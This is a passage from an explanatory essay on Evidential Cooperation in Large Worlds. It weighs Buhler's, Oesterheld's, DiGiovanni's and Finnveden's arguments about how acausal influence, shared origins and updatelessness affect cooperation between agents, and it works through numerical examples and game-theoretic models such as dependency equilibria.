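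One way to learn about the linked agents would be to treat them as a fair sample of a larger group. Buhler calls this the strong representativity argument. It assumes that the agents linked to Alice have roughly the same mix of values as all superrationalists, meaning all agents willing to cooperate acausally with those whose decisions are linked to theirs. Since we have slight evidence about what superrationalists value and how to help them, Alice should use it when she chooses her work.

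Buhler accepts that Oesterheld makes a good case for the evidence about superrationalists in general, but doubts that the agents linked to Alice resemble them. He argues that two agents' decisions are most likely linked because the agents share an origin, such as genes, experiences or design. Genes and experiences probably also strongly influence what the agents value. So if Alice learns that her decision is linked to another agent's, she has strong evidence that this agent's values are not those of a randomly chosen superrationalist.

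Buhler considers it obvious that an agent's origins shape its values as well as its decisions. That is plausible for people, whose upbringing affects both how they reason and what they care about, but it is less clear for AI systems. The three agents who clap, whirr and stamp in the earlier example might be copies of one language model, yet each wants the money for itself.

### How much common origin explains

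Buhler argues that links usually come from a common origin. He imagines that Alice, after lunch, plays a one-shot prisoner's dilemma against two opponents: herself before lunch, and a superrationalist picked at random from the multiverse who has no common origin with her. He hopes readers would bet very confidently that the earlier Alice is more likely to be linked to the later Alice, and he takes this bet as agreement with his claim.

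Someone could bet on the earlier Alice and still expect most links to be with strangers. The bet compares two individuals, while Buhler's claim concerns all the agents linked to Alice, and strangers could vastly outnumber her near copies. Suppose a near copy has a 90% chance of being linked to her and a stranger has a 0.1% chance. If there are a million strangers for every near copy, she should expect about 1,100 linked strangers for every linked near copy.

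But Buhler's practical conclusion doesn't require most linked agents to share Alice's values. In the million-agent model, cooperating is worthwhile only if you influence about 32 agents with other values for each one who shares yours. With an influence ratio of 10, you would influence only about 10, so ECL could fail even if most linked agents had different values.

Buhler suggests in a footnote that the gains from trade might be fairly large even if very few linked agents have different values, as long as the total number is enormous or infinite. He adds that there are probably considerations against this. One follows from the model, in which a larger universe also contains more linked agents who share your values, so the gain and the loss from cooperating both grow and their ratio stays the same.

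A different complication works in ECL's favour. The influence ratio averages over all agents who share your values, and many of them may have nothing else in common with you. If links come mainly from a common origin, an alien who wants to reduce suffering is hardly more linked to Alice than an alien who wants to make art. Suppose Alice has an influence of 0.9 on agents with her origin and 0.001 on everyone else, and that all the agents with her origin share her values. The ratio then depends on how many of the agents who share her values also share her origin:

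| Share of same-valued agents who have Alice's origin | Average influence on same-valued agents | Influence ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.0011 | 1.1 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.0019 | 1.9 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.0100 | 10 |

The ratio passes the threshold when this share is about 1 in 440. If some agents with her origin had different values, as many humans do, her average influence on agents with other values would rise and the ratio would fall. So a shared origin is a reason to expect a ratio above 1, but how far above depends on how common her values are among agents with completely different histories.

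### The comparison with convergent evolution

Buhler compares linked decisions to similarities between animals. If two animals look and behave exactly alike, the reason is probably common ancestry. Convergent evolution, in which unrelated lineages develop similar traits, can also produce close similarities, but much more rarely. Buhler thinks it would be rarer still for agents with totally different origins to meet all his conditions for a linked decision.

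The comparison is weaker for distant agents than for animals. Animals on Earth are all related, so common ancestry is always a possible explanation for their similarities. A civilisation in a distant region of space shares no ancestor with us, so if its members decide as we do, they must have come to do so independently. Everett branches that split from ours after life began are an exception. Buhler puts "origin" in quotation marks and counts shared experiences and architectures as well as genes, so he seems to mean similar histories rather than literal descent.

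On that reading, the comparison supports the claim that agents with very different histories rarely resemble each other in detail, though they may still resemble each other in broad function. Octopuses and vertebrates separately evolved eyes with a lens and a retina, but their retinas are wired differently. If agents' decisions can be linked through a similarity in broad function alone, convergence could produce many links, but it will produce very few if the details have to match too. The comparison can't settle which is required, since that is the dispute about fragility again.

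### Whether the agents with other values are a fair sample

Someone who accepts the argument from common origin could still assume that, apart from those who share Alice's values, the linked agents are representative of superrationalists. Buhler calls this the weak representativity argument. It also requires a reasonably reliable estimate of the ratio of linked agents with different values to those who share hers.

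Buhler rejects both parts. An agent with different values can be linked to Alice only if it developed its way of deciding through one of a few narrow paths, and he thinks it would be "incredibly surprising" if superrationalists of every kind were about equally likely to take those paths. He also knows of no sensible way to estimate the numbers, because he expects small differences to matter so much. He therefore concludes that the agents linked to a person either roughly share that person's values or have values that are very hard to predict.

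A biased sample would matter because Alice could spend her resources on the wrong values. Suppose she and everyone linked to her make the same mistake, so that half of what each cooperator gives goes to agents whose decisions aren't linked to theirs. Each $1 given up then produces $1.50 for the linked agents instead of $3. The threshold for the influence ratio falls from about 3.1 to 1.5, so cooperation is no longer worthwhile at a ratio of 2.

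Alice might try to avoid the mistake by working out how different agents could come to be linked to her and what values each path would give them. Buhler thinks this would take simulations that are extremely accurate and need a lot of computing power, and the answer would apply only to Alice, since other people have different linked agents. He doesn't think she should act on rough guesses either, partly because there are many more ways to promote something irrelevant than to promote the right thing. If she tried, she would be more likely to become a "sucker" than to gain from trade. He thinks she should carry on as if she had never heard of ECL, at least until someone gives her good evidence to do otherwise.

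Buhler admits that this case depends on intuitions, but says they come from his conditions for a linked decision. He adds that the people who disagreed with him seemed to assume that accepting superrationality was almost enough for a link. He also thinks that anyone who claims linked agents are representative has the burden of proof.

That is a fair criticism of confident claims about what distant agents want. But if Alice doesn't know how her linked agents differ from other superrationalists, the mix of values among superrationalists in general is still a natural starting point, and she can shift it towards her own values to allow for common origin. Her uncertainty is a reason to expect smaller gains, but it doesn't show that there are none.

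Oesterheld concedes that it appears impossible, with current knowledge, to say what ECL recommends on particular issues such as abortion or the death penalty, but he thinks evolutionary psychology and the study of cultural evolution provide at least weak evidence about what superrationalists value. His main practical recommendations require little knowledge of specific values. They are to promote ordinary cooperation, moral pluralism and moral reflection, and to make sure that our descendants, who should be better at finding out how to help distant agents, take part in superrational cooperation. Buhler doubts that Alice has any such easy opportunities, so he and Oesterheld disagree about whether this kind of broad help would reach the agents linked to her.

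### DiGiovanni's version

Buhler considers his piece superseded by DiGiovanni's *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, which he says makes the same case better. (CLR lists that post under December 2025, but Buhler dates it to 2024, with a first version from 2023.)

DiGiovanni sketches a model of decision-making in which agents would plausibly be much more correlated with those who share their values than with those who don't.

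The claim therefore depends on the model, and DiGiovanni presents it as plausible, not established. "Much more" also doesn't specify whether the ratio is above or below the threshold. When sharing the post on the forum LessWrong, DiGiovanni wrote that the argument "basically holds up", subject to the disclaimers at the top of the post, but that other topics were more important.

### Whether values and decision theories are independent

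Oesterheld takes the opposite position, arguing that instrumental rationality, or skill at choosing means to one's goals, can vary independently of values. He concludes that our decisions about whether to cooperate correlate with those of agents with different values. Without this correlation, he writes, we would not need to cooperate with these agents, except where agents have to coordinate.

Calling values and decision theory independent can mean that any combination of the two is possible, or that knowing one doesn't help predict the other. Height and foot size are independent only in the first sense, since a tall person can have small feet but usually has large ones. Buhler agrees that an agent can arrive at Alice's decision theory without sharing her values. He denies that values and linked decisions are unrelated in practice, so showing that every combination is possible doesn't answer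 his objection.

Values might also affect decisions directly. Oesterheld's conditions for taking part in ECL include being at least somewhat consequentialist and caring about what happens in other parts of the multiverse. Agents with purely local concerns, such as the welfare of their own family, are therefore poor candidates for cooperation however they make decisions, and even on Oesterheld's account the participants are not a random sample of all agents. This doesn't by itself raise the influence ratio, because an agent who wants less suffering everywhere and one who wants more art everywhere can both meet the conditions.

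The people who have studied ECL provide a little evidence that values and ways of deciding go together in humans. Buhler attributes the case for changing priorities because of ECL to "some s-risk researchers", so at least some of its early supporters shared an unusual concern as well as an unusual view of decision theory. But these researchers form a small community whose members comment on each other's drafts, and they may simply have heard about ECL from one another.

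### What surveys can show

Supporters of the broad view sometimes point out that people with different values seem to share views on decision theory. A survey could test this by comparing people's answers about Newcomb's problem with their answers about ethics. If nearly everyone who took one box held the same moral theory, that would support Buhler's view. If the two sets of answers were unrelated, values would not determine which decision theory people accept.

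Philosophers are divided on the decision theory alone. In the survey that Oesterheld cites, about 30% were two-boxers and 20% were one-boxers, so two philosophers picked at random from those who chose would agree 52% of the time, barely above the 50% expected from coin tosses. Many pairs of philosophers with different values must give the same answer, but so many pairs would agree by chance that this is little evidence of whether their choices are linked.

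Even a stronger survey result would not settle the influence ratio. Suppose you are a utilitarian and divide philosophers into utilitarians and everyone else. You think the share who take one box is equally likely to be 30% or 50% in each group. If you then choose one box, that is some evidence that the share among utilitarians is 50%. How much evidence this gives you about everyone else depends on how likely you think it is that the two groups have the same share.

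| Chance that both groups have the same share | Influence on a random utilitarian | Influence on a random non-utilitarian | Influence ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.042 | 0.042 | 1 |
| 80% | 0.042 | 0.025 | 1.7 |
| 60% | 0.042 | 0.008 | 5 |
| 50% | 0.042 | 0 | infinite |

In every row, you expect 40% of each group to take one box, and a survey could find that 50% of each group does. The ratio depends on whether the two shares tend to rise and fall together, which one survey can't show because it provides only a single pair of shares. If you are equally unsure about both groups, the ratio is 1 divided by the correlation between their shares, so it is below the threshold of about 3 only if the correlation is more than about a third. To measure the correlation, you would need many communities, ideally whole civilisations, that had each worked out decision theory independently.

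Surveys of people also can't show whether agreement comes from a common origin or from convergence. Philosophers have similar genes and have read many of the same books. If philosophers with different ethics agreed about Newcomb's problem, Buhler could attribute the agreement to their shared education and still expect no link with aliens. The survey would be evidence only against his narrower claim that a common origin brings common values.

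Finally, answering Newcomb's problem is different from deciding to cooperate. Two people who both take one box may disagree, as John and Arif did, about whether their choices are linked to anyone else's. A more relevant survey would ask people with different values whether they would make the abstract commitment proposed in *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds*, and why.

### How small differences add up

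The ratio can become high even if shared values make only a slight difference to each step of an agent's reasoning. Suppose, as in the earlier illustration, that a decision rests on k judgments and your influence on another agent is the probability that all of them match, q^k, where q is the probability that any one of them matches. Let q be 0.99 for agents who share your values and 0.95 for other agents. The table also includes two other ways of deciding from that illustration.

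| How the decision is made | Influence on agents with your values | Influence on other agents | Influence ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 judgments, all of which must match | 0.90 | 0.60 | 1.5 |
| 27 judgments, all of which must match | 0.76 | 0.25 | 3.0 |
| 50 judgments, all of which must match | 0.61 | 0.08 | 7.9 |
| Very many judgments, with the majority deciding | 0.91 | 0.80 | 1.1 |
| 50 steps, each passed 90% of the time, with any failure leading to defection | 0.95 | 0.78 | 1.2 |

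In the million-agent model, cooperating is about twice as good as defecting with 10 judgments, but about 0.4 times as good with 50. The ratio falls below 1 between 27 and 28 judgments. Your influence on agents with other values is still about 0.25 at that point, which would be more than enough to favor cooperating if that influence were all that mattered.

If the majority decides, the ratio stays close to 1 however many judgments there are. In a chain of steps like Buhler's own procedure, where an agent defects as soon as it gives up, the ratio grows slowly with each step, reaching about 1.5 after 100 steps and passing the threshold only after about 280. In this illustration, small differences across 50 judgments produce a high ratio only if a single mismatch is enough to break the link.

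The result is also very sensitive to the probability of a match on each judgment. If agents with other values match you with probability 0.98 instead of 0.95, the ratio for 50 judgments falls from 7.9 to 1.7, and nobody can measure how often aliens agree with us precisely enough to tell those two probabilities apart.

Your relative influence on the two groups also depends on how many of the judgments involve values. Suppose that 40 of the 50 are about questions such as whether EDT is correct or whether the universe is large, and that all agents match you on each of these with probability 0.99. Values affect only the other 10. On each of those, agents who share your values still match you with probability 0.99, but agents with other values match you with probability 0.95. Your influence is then 0.61 on agents who share your values and 0.40 on the rest, a ratio of 1.5. The 40 judgments reduce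 your influence on both groups by the same factor, so they don't affect the ratio.

Oesterheld's argument is strongest when values enter a decision at only a few points. An abstract commitment to cooperate may come close to this, since the reasons for making it don't involve any particular goal. Alice's choice of career probably doesn't, because at many steps she has to judge how much good, by her own standards, she would be giving up.

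## How knowledge and differing beliefs change influence

So far, influence has depended mostly on how alike two agents are. But influence is a difference between two probabilities, and learning something or thinking something through can change those probabilities even if the agents remain exactly as alike. Your reason for choosing can also change them.

### Choosing because of the influence

Suppose you often give money to strangers because you feel sorry for them. People with a temperament like yours probably do the same, so each time you give, you have some evidence that they give too. This is influence, but to use it, you would have to give because your giving makes it more likely that others will. You would then be giving for a different reason than they are.

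Chi and Aldred distinguish your total influence on an agent from your relevant influence, the part that remains when that influence is your reason for choosing. They find it plausible that the acausal reasoning in your decision can influence only the acausal reasoning in someone else's. If so, ECL lets you cooperate only with agents who also take acausal influence seriously, however much other agents resemble you.

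This example, with invented numbers, shows how the rest of the influence disappears. You and a stranger are playing Alice and Bob's game, in which each can pay $1 to send the other $3. You know that the two of you have the same temperament, and you think it is equally likely to be generous or ungenerous. Generous people pay 80% of the time and ungenerous people 20%. If you pay on impulse, you should become 80% confident that you are both generous, which gives the stranger a 68% chance of paying. If you don't pay, the chance is 32%. Your influence is the difference, 0.36, which is just above the 1/3 needed to make paying worthwhile.

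Now suppose you pay because you did this calculation. The calculation explains why you paid, so you learn nothing about your temperament. The stranger's chance of paying stays at 50%, and you gave up $1 for nothing. Oesterheld illustrates the same effect with a lawn. Once you know the sprinkler has been on, wet grass is no longer evidence that it has rained.

Only a small share of agents may be left to influence. Oesterheld supposes that 99.99% of agents don't correlate with us at all on whether to cooperate superrationally. Cooperation could still be worthwhile, even though it also benefits many free riders. If the remaining 0.01% consists of a billion agents, and your cooperation raises each one's probability of cooperating by one percentage point, you can expect 10 million more cooperators.

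In the million-agent model, this restriction does not change the influence ratio if agents who share your values are as likely as everyone else to take acausal influence seriously. If they are twice as likely, the ratio doubles from 2 to 4, above the threshold of 3.06.

A commenter on *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* raises a related objection, that you need a reason to think your decision still correlates with someone else's once you take the correlation into account. If the two of you were alike except that you do ECL and they don't, doing ECL may itself break the correlation. Your whole decision process has to match theirs, including your reasoning about whether it matches. The commenter expects that working this out would look much like acausal trade, in which agents typically model each other and each helps on condition that the other does.

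A commenter in the same thread agrees that the reasoning is often circular but says that ECL doesn't strictly require this. In principle, the commenter says, you could do ECL with a rock if you believed it was more likely to fall when you took one action than another, though that would be a strange belief. The commenter is right that EDT requires only a conditional probability. But unlike a rock, another reasoner may base its actions on what it concludes about you.

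Suppose two agents will each pay in Alice and Bob's game if their influence is above 1/3. If each thinks the other's deliberation will probably end as its own does, both have enough influence and can pay. If each is already sure that the other will find no link and refuse, neither has any influence and both refuse. The same two agents could end up in either position, so their similarity doesn't determine how much influence they have.

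### The devious postal worker

Learning what the other players will do can also remove your influence. In a story by Oesterheld, you are one of 20 players in the donation game, where cooperating gives every other player $2 and defecting gives you $5. You write C for "cooperate" on a postcard and take it to the post office. The postal worker reads it and tells you that the staff have bet on these games for years and can now predict the replies almost perfectly. They predict that 18 of your 19 fellow players will defect and one will cooperate. The worker then hands back your card with a pen so that you can change your answer.

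Before this conversation, cooperating was worthwhile if your influence on each player was more than 5/38, or about 0.13. With an influence of 0.5, you could expect 9.5 more cooperators, worth $19 to you, for the $5 you gave up. Now you are almost certain that you will get $2 from the one cooperator whatever you write, and defecting would bring your total to $7. The worker's prediction screens off your choice, which means your choice gives you no further evidence about what the others do.

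The news has to be reliable enough to have this effect. Suppose you think there is a 10% chance, whichever letter you send, that the worker made the prediction up, in which case your influence is still 0.5. Cooperating then brings you an expected $1.90 instead of $19, so you should defect. If that chance were above about 26%, you should still cooperate.

The worker tells every player much the same thing, and most of them defect for the same reason. Hearing that all 19 others were cooperating would also have given you a reason to defect, because you would get $43 by defecting and only $38 by cooperating. Everyone else who heard this would have had the same reason. Each player does better by using the information, but the group would have done better without it. Oesterheld sums this up by saying that lack of knowledge is evidential power.

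You can lose acausal influence by calculating as well as by learning facts from other people. Suppose a perfect predictor tells you that the 100th digit of π is 7 if you raise your arm and 1 if you don't. Oesterheld thinks you can then determine the digit, in the acausal sense, but only until you find out what it is. An agent that thinks long enough about how other reasoners decide might work out what they will do before it chooses, and it would then learn nothing new about them from its own choice.

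### Committing before you learn

One reply is that you should have decided before you met the postal worker. If every player commits in advance to cooperating whatever the worker says, a pessimistic prediction can no longer be self-fulfilling. Making this commitment also gives you reason to expect that similar players are making it too, and therefore that the worker's news will be good.

Oesterheld supports this reply with a problem called counterfactual mugging. A perfect predictor flips a coin. If the coin lands tails, the predictor asks you for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor gives you $10,000, but only if it predicted that you would have paid after tails. Suppose the coin lands tails. Paying now gains you nothing, but before the flip, a commitment to pay had an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950.

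An agent could make a separate commitment for each such problem, or it could adopt a general rule of doing whatever it would have committed to before it learned its present information. Decision theorists call following this rule updatelessness. An updateless agent still responds to what it learns. For example, it throws away an apple that tastes foul, because it would have committed in advance to doing so. Its behaviour differs from other agents' only when advance knowledge of how it would respond changes what it can expect.

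The reply assumes that your choice of policy correlated with the others' choices before you knew what they would do. Updatelessness only preserves influence you had earlier, so if the others never considered such a commitment, you will hear that 18 players are defecting, cooperate anyway and leave with $2 instead of $7.

It also assumes that you made the commitment, or already followed a theory that includes it. Oesterheld argues that if you had reasoned correctly about decision theory all along, you would cooperate in the postal worker's game without having committed to that game in particular. This argument doesn't cover someone who first thinks about decision theory on the way home from the post office. Other arguments for updatelessness would, but Oesterheld considers them complicated and not well established, and doesn't rely on them.

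The commenter on *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* doubted that you can commit your future self to helping a broad range of values, because they think your later self's knowledge screens off any influence on your earlier self. When your later self helps at a cost to your own values, it knows that it didn't choose the act simply by asking what was best for that broad range.

DiGiovanni suggests that only logical identities may survive conditioning on the right information, which would limit influence further. Two decisions are logically identical if they are outputs of the same computation. Other correlations would come from shared facts about the agents, such as a similar temperament, and would disappear once you knew those facts.

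This happens to the two error-prone agents from earlier once they know what the ideal theory recommends. With an exact copy, your influence would still be 1 even if you learned everything about your shared program except its output. If DiGiovanni is right, the fragile view holds for EDT agents who know enough, but that doesn't show it holds for people who know as little about themselves and others as we do. An updateless agent could also keep judging its policies by what it believed before it learned those facts.

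### Which evidence preserves influence

Not all information about other agents reduces influence. Finnveden gives a condition under which new evidence leaves your influence the same on average. Let e stand for each possible result of an investigation. Your influence on Bob is

d(B | A) = Σ p(e | x) p(x′ | x, e) − Σ p(e | y) p(x′ | y, e)

If your choice between x and y tells you nothing about the result, p(e | x) and p(e | y) both equal p(e), and the formula becomes

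d(B | A) = Σ p(e) d(B | A, e)

The average of your possible influences after the investigation then equals your influence before it. For example, you may have an influence of 0.5 on Bob because his algorithm is equally likely to be just like yours or completely different. When you find out which, your influence becomes 1 or 0, and the average is still 0.5.

Learning what the ideal theory recommends doesn't meet this condition. If each agent errs 10% of the time, the theory is 90% likely to recommend cooperation if you cooperate, but only 10% likely if you defect. Its recommendation therefore correlates with your choice, and learning it reduces your influence from 0.64 to 0, whatever the recommendation is. DiGiovanni's suggestion requires evidence of this kind.

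Finnveden's plainest example of harmful evidence is your own decision. Suppose Alice takes her own choice into account when she asks how much influence Carol has over her. If Alice has chosen to help, the probability that she helps is 1 whatever Carol does, and if she has chosen not to, it is 0. Either way, Carol's influence appears to be zero, and they both lose their reason to cooperate. Finnveden guesses that Alice can safely use any other information, as long as it isn't a causal consequence of her choice. Finnveden assumes here that no agent can observe anything that correlates with another's choice, so the guess doesn't apply to cases like the postal worker's.

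### A circle of one-way influence

Different observations can give two agents different amounts of influence on each other. Finnveden gives an example that drops the assumption that agents can't observe one another's choices. Alice, Bob and Carol sit in a circle, with Bob on Alice's left and Carol on her right. Each can pay $1 to send $10 to the person on their right, but first learns whether that person has paid. Because someone has to go first, a randomly chosen player gets a made-up report. Alice has probably seen what Carol did, so her own choice tells her little about Carol. She hasn't seen Bob's choice, so she can still have a lot of influence on him. The same is true for the others, so each player mainly influences the person on their left, without anyone having made a mistake.

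A simpler version illustrates with numbers the earlier idea that people in such a circle should help whoever influences them. Each person now has two buttons, one for each of the other two people. Pressing a button costs $1 and sends that person $3. Alice has an influence of 0.5 on Bob, Bob has 0.5 on Carol, and Carol has 0.5 on Alice. All other influences are zero.

If Alice helps Carol, who can influence her, Bob's matching act is to help Alice, who can influence him. Alice then gains 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50. If she instead helps Bob, whom she can influence, his matching act is to help Carol, whom he can influence, so Alice loses $1 and gains nothing. Bob and Carol reason in the same way, so each person helps the one who can influence them.

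This also determines which evidence is worth paying for. Suppose each influence of 0.5 means that the true influence is equally likely to be 1 or 0, independently of the others. For $0.10, anyone can learn the true influence for any one of the three links. The table shows what Alice can expect from three policies if her influence on Bob leads him to adopt the matching policy.

| Alice's policy | Expected cost | Expected receipts | Net gain |
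|---|---|---|---|
| Send $3 to Carol without checking | $1.00 | $1.50 | $0.50 |
| Send it only if Alice can influence Bob | $0.60 | $0.75 | $0.15 |
| Send it only if Carol can influence Alice | $0.60 | $1.50 | $0.90 |

Under the second policy, Alice pays only if she can influence Bob, since that is her only reason to pay. Bob's matching policy is to pay only if he can influence Carol, so even when Alice does influence him, he keeps his money half the time. Under the third policy, Bob checks whether Alice can influence him. Whenever she can, he finds out and pays, so Alice loses nothing from his checking.

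Finnveden concludes that you should investigate who can influence you, and investigate whom you can influence only when that bears on something else, such as who can influence you. Taken at face value, this means an agent interested in ECL could trust its first guess about how far its own influence reaches. Finnveden calls the conclusion "quite wild" and is still puzzled by it.

In symmetrical cases, however, the result is closer to common sense. Suppose Alice and Bob play their usual game and think their influence on each other is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.1. Paying gains each of them $0.50 on average in the first case and loses $0.70 in the second, so paying without checking loses $0.10 on average. If they check and pay only in the first case, each gains $0.25 on average, minus the cost of checking. Because the influence is symmetrical, finding out how much the other player can influence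 them also tells them how much they can influence the other player.

### Why a successor keeps its parent's commitments

An agent can also choose what kind of agent will act for it later. In Finnveden's example, Alice and Bob each deploy a successor, and the successors then play a game in which each can pay $1 to send the other $10. Each successor is either a program that always defects or an updateless EDT agent that decides using the original beliefs of whoever deployed it. If both successors are updateless agents, they will almost certainly make the same choice. Alice thinks that Bob is equally likely to deploy either kind, and that her own choice tells her nothing about his.

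If Alice deploys the updateless agent, it will cooperate, because paying $1 for an even chance of $10 is worth $4 on average. But Alice can't influence which successor Bob deploys or what it does, so her successor's payment would cost her $1 and bring her nothing. She therefore deploys the program that defects.

If Alice's choice of successor had influenced Bob's, she would have wanted a successor that helped him. Finnveden infers that an EDT agent wants its successor to benefit the agents that the parent correlated with when it made the choice, whatever new correlations the successor has. The successor should also keep investigating which agents those were. (If Alice and Bob could see each other's successors, deploying the updateless agent would be much better.)

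An EDT agent that doesn't modify itself has a corresponding reason to avoid some information. New evidence may link its later self to different agents, and the later self would then act to benefit those agents instead. Learning about its bargaining position too early might also prevent a useful deal. Suppose Alice and Bob each have a 50% chance of becoming powerful. Both may gain from agreeing that if only one becomes powerful, that one will help the other. If they learn who is powerful before committing, the powerful one no longer has a reason to agree.

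### Whether influence has a correct value

Alice and Bob may disagree about the link between them even after sharing all their evidence. Some researchers on acausal trade argue that there may be no correct answer, because influence depends partly on probabilities that are never tested.

Consider two people who both want humans to be happy and are wondering whether to spend a little on making paperclips, in the hope that a distant AI that wants paperclips will spend a little on human happiness. These are their estimates of the chance that the AI helps, with illustrative figures:

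| | If they make paperclips | If they don't | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Second person | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.05 |

If they made the paperclips and could somehow find out what the AI did, that would test the 0.90, on which they agree, but not the 0.30 or the 0.85, which concern a choice they didn't make. If the AI's decision follows from its program, there is a mathematical fact about what it does, but perhaps no fact about how likely it would have been to help if they had chosen differently. So the two people could predict everything that anyone can check equally well and still disagree about their influence.

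People usually expect evidence and intelligence to bring beliefs together, because mistakes have bad consequences. This pressure is weaker for beliefs about untaken options. Suppose Alice is considering a commitment that she hopes will lead Bob to cooperate. Using her rules of thumb, she predicts that he would react badly, so she doesn't make it. Bob, using his own rules of thumb, believes he would have reciprocated. They fail to cooperate, and because neither sees a prediction fail, they may repeat the pattern indefinitely.

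Finnveden reaches a similar view by a different argument. If EDT requires only agents and their probabilities, with no objective connection between the agents, it isn't clear why Alice's estimate of her influence on Bob should match his estimate of his influence on her, since they could rely on different intuitions. Finnveden adds that there may still be strong constraints on what an agent can reasonably believe, and that these might often make the estimates match.

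One reply relies on such constraints. Oesterheld expects the answer to the question of how decisions correlate to depend on an agent's prior probabilities, but he thinks it probably still makes sense to speak of a correct answer. A correct answer would settle a disagreement between agents with different priors only if some priors are also more correct than others.

Another reply is that agents apply the same rules of thumb to every option, including those they end up rejecting, because they don't know while deliberating which one they will take. Rules that have predicted other programs well therefore deserve some trust here too. The two people considering paperclips could test their methods on many questions with answers they can check, then rely more on whichever method did better. The belief that a near copy will do what you do would pass such tests easily, but a belief about how an alien's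 reasoning correlates with yours is much further from anything you can test.

Agents who meet repeatedly could also try an unexpected option now and then. This would sometimes reveal a chance to cooperate that both had missed, though it could also disrupt cooperation that was working. Such experiments don't help with ECL, because you never see how distant agents respond.

Very capable agents might converge anyway, if a small set of methods is the most efficient way to predict other programs. One proponent of the argument from untested probabilities expects superintelligent AIs to converge enough to cooperate, and gives about a 20% chance that this problem would stop them, assuming cooperation is their only aim.

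Agents can also sometimes cooperate while they still disagree. Finnveden considers Alice and Bob's game again, with the influence either 0.5 or 0.1. This time Alice thinks there is a 10% chance that it is 0.5, while Bob thinks there is a 50% chance. If they can check and pay only when it is 0.5, Alice expects to gain $0.05 and Bob $0.25, before the cost of checking, so a cheap enough check is worthwhile for both. This works if they disagree about which algorithm the other uses, or if they would reach the same conclusion after more reflection, but not if their priors would still differ after any amount of reflection.

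If influence has no correct value, the fragile and broad views are two ways of assigning probabilities, and neither side can show that the other has made a mistake. The fragile view then can't refute ECL for everyone. Under EDT, a supporter of the broad view who estimates an influence of 0.6 on a stranger has a reason to cooperate, while a supporter of the fragile view who estimates 0.05 may have none.

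The broad view gains less from this than it might seem to, because distant agents act on their own estimates. Someone who thinks they have no influence on you won't cooperate because of a link with you, however strong you think the link is. Disagreement about links is therefore another difference between agents, as with John and Arif, and your own estimate should allow for it. Suppose you have an influence of 0.6 on agents who judge links as you do and none on the rest. If a quarter of agents with other values judge links as you do, your average influence on that group is 0.15. ECL could still work in a large universe with an average that low. But if three-quarters of the agents who share your values also judge links as you do, your average influence on them is 0.45. That is three times your influence on the other group, almost exactly the threshold ratio in the million-agent model.

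## What formal models show about agents that are similar but not identical

The figures for influence given so far have been guesses or simple illustrations. Game theorists have built models in which agents can differ by degrees, and have proved which outcomes are stable in them. Some models start from beliefs about how the agents' choices depend on one another. In others, the agents are computer programs that can read each other's code or measure how similar they are.

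A set of choices is usually considered stable if it is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player would gain by changing only their own choice. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, the only Nash equilibrium is for both to defect, because each player treats the other's choice as fixed, as a CDT agent does.

### Dependency equilibria

*Dependency equilibria* (2024) recounts that the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn proposed a different standard in 2003, the dependency equilibrium, to show how cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma could be rational. A dependency equilibrium is a joint probability distribution over the players' actions that all the players believe. Every action with positive probability must be at least as good for the player as any alternative, when players calculate expected payoffs using probabilities conditional on their own action. It is therefore an equilibrium for EDT agents.

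Suppose again that mutual cooperation pays 3, mutual defection 1, a lone defector 4 and a lone cooperator 0. This distribution is a dependency equilibrium:

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| **You defect** | 1/6 | 1/3 |

If you cooperate, the other player cooperates with probability 2/3, so your expected payoff is 3 × 2/3 = 2. If you defect, they cooperate with probability 1/3, so your expected payoff is 4 × 1/3 + 1 × 2/3 = 2. Since the payoffs are equal, both actions can have positive probability in equilibrium. Your influence is 1/3, which is the threshold for cooperating in this game. If the players matched more often, with probability 0.4 for each matching outcome and 0.1 for each mixed one, cooperating would be worth 2.4 and defecting 1.6. This would not be an equilibrium because nobody would have a reason to defect.

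If both players are certain to cooperate, defecting has probability zero, so the expected payoff given defection is undefined. Spohn's definition handles this by using a series of distributions that approach certainty. Suppose there is a 0.99 probability that both players cooperate and a 0.01 probability that both defect. Cooperating then has an expected payoff of 3, and defecting has an expected payoff of 1. These payoffs stay the same as the 0.01 shrinks toward zero, so mutual cooperation is a dependency equilibrium. Mutual defection is also a dependency equilibrium, because every Nash equilibrium is one.

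### Treutlein's model

Treutlein extends dependency equilibria to large populations whose members don't know one another's values. Each player lives in a separate universe and has a type, which covers its values and circumstances. All players start with the same probabilities for everyone's types, and each then learns only its own type. Treutlein assumes that a player's payoff is the sum of what each universe contributes. In a Nash equilibrium of this game, all players pursue their own values and ignore everyone else's.

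In one of Treutlein's examples there are two equally common types. A player who cooperates produces 2 units of value for each type, while a player who defects produces 3 for its own type and nothing for the other. Players of the same type always choose alike. With only one other player, cooperating is worth at most 4 and defecting at least 4.5, so both defect. With ten other players, the two options are worth

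- cooperating: 12 + 10x
- defecting: 18 + 10y

Here x is the probability that players of the other type cooperate if you do, and y is the probability that they cooperate if you don't. Your influence on the other type is x − y, and cooperating is better if it is more than 0.6. With a hundred other players the threshold is 0.51, and it approaches 0.5 as the population grows. Since your influence on your own type is 1, the influence ratio must be below 2 in that limit for cooperating to be better. The formula from the million-agent model also gives a threshold of 2 for a gain factor of 4/3 and a share of one half.

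Treutlein proves more generally that any outcome at least as good for every type as the Nash equilibrium is a dependency equilibrium. The proof constructs a belief that everyone else will keep to the compromise if you do, and will go back to pursuing their own values if you don't. Anyone who believes this has a good reason to keep to the compromise. But the model doesn't justify the belief, and a similar belief would support any other compromise that leaves nobody worse off than the Nash equilibrium. Treutlein also proves that if the players' actions are independent throughout, only Nash equilibria remain.

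Because so many compromises qualify, the players need a way to pick one. Treutlein suggests the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the players' gains over what they would get without a deal. Suppose Alice has 10 units of resources and Bob has 5, each in their own universe. Alice gets 1 unit of utility from every unit spent on her goal. Bob has diminishing returns in each universe, where z units spent on his goal give him √(2z) units of utility. If both pursue only their own goals, Alice gets 10 and Bob about 3.16. Under the bargaining solution, Alice spends about 1.85 units on Bob's goal and Bob spends about 3.15 on hers, which raises her utility to about 11.3 and his to about 3.84.

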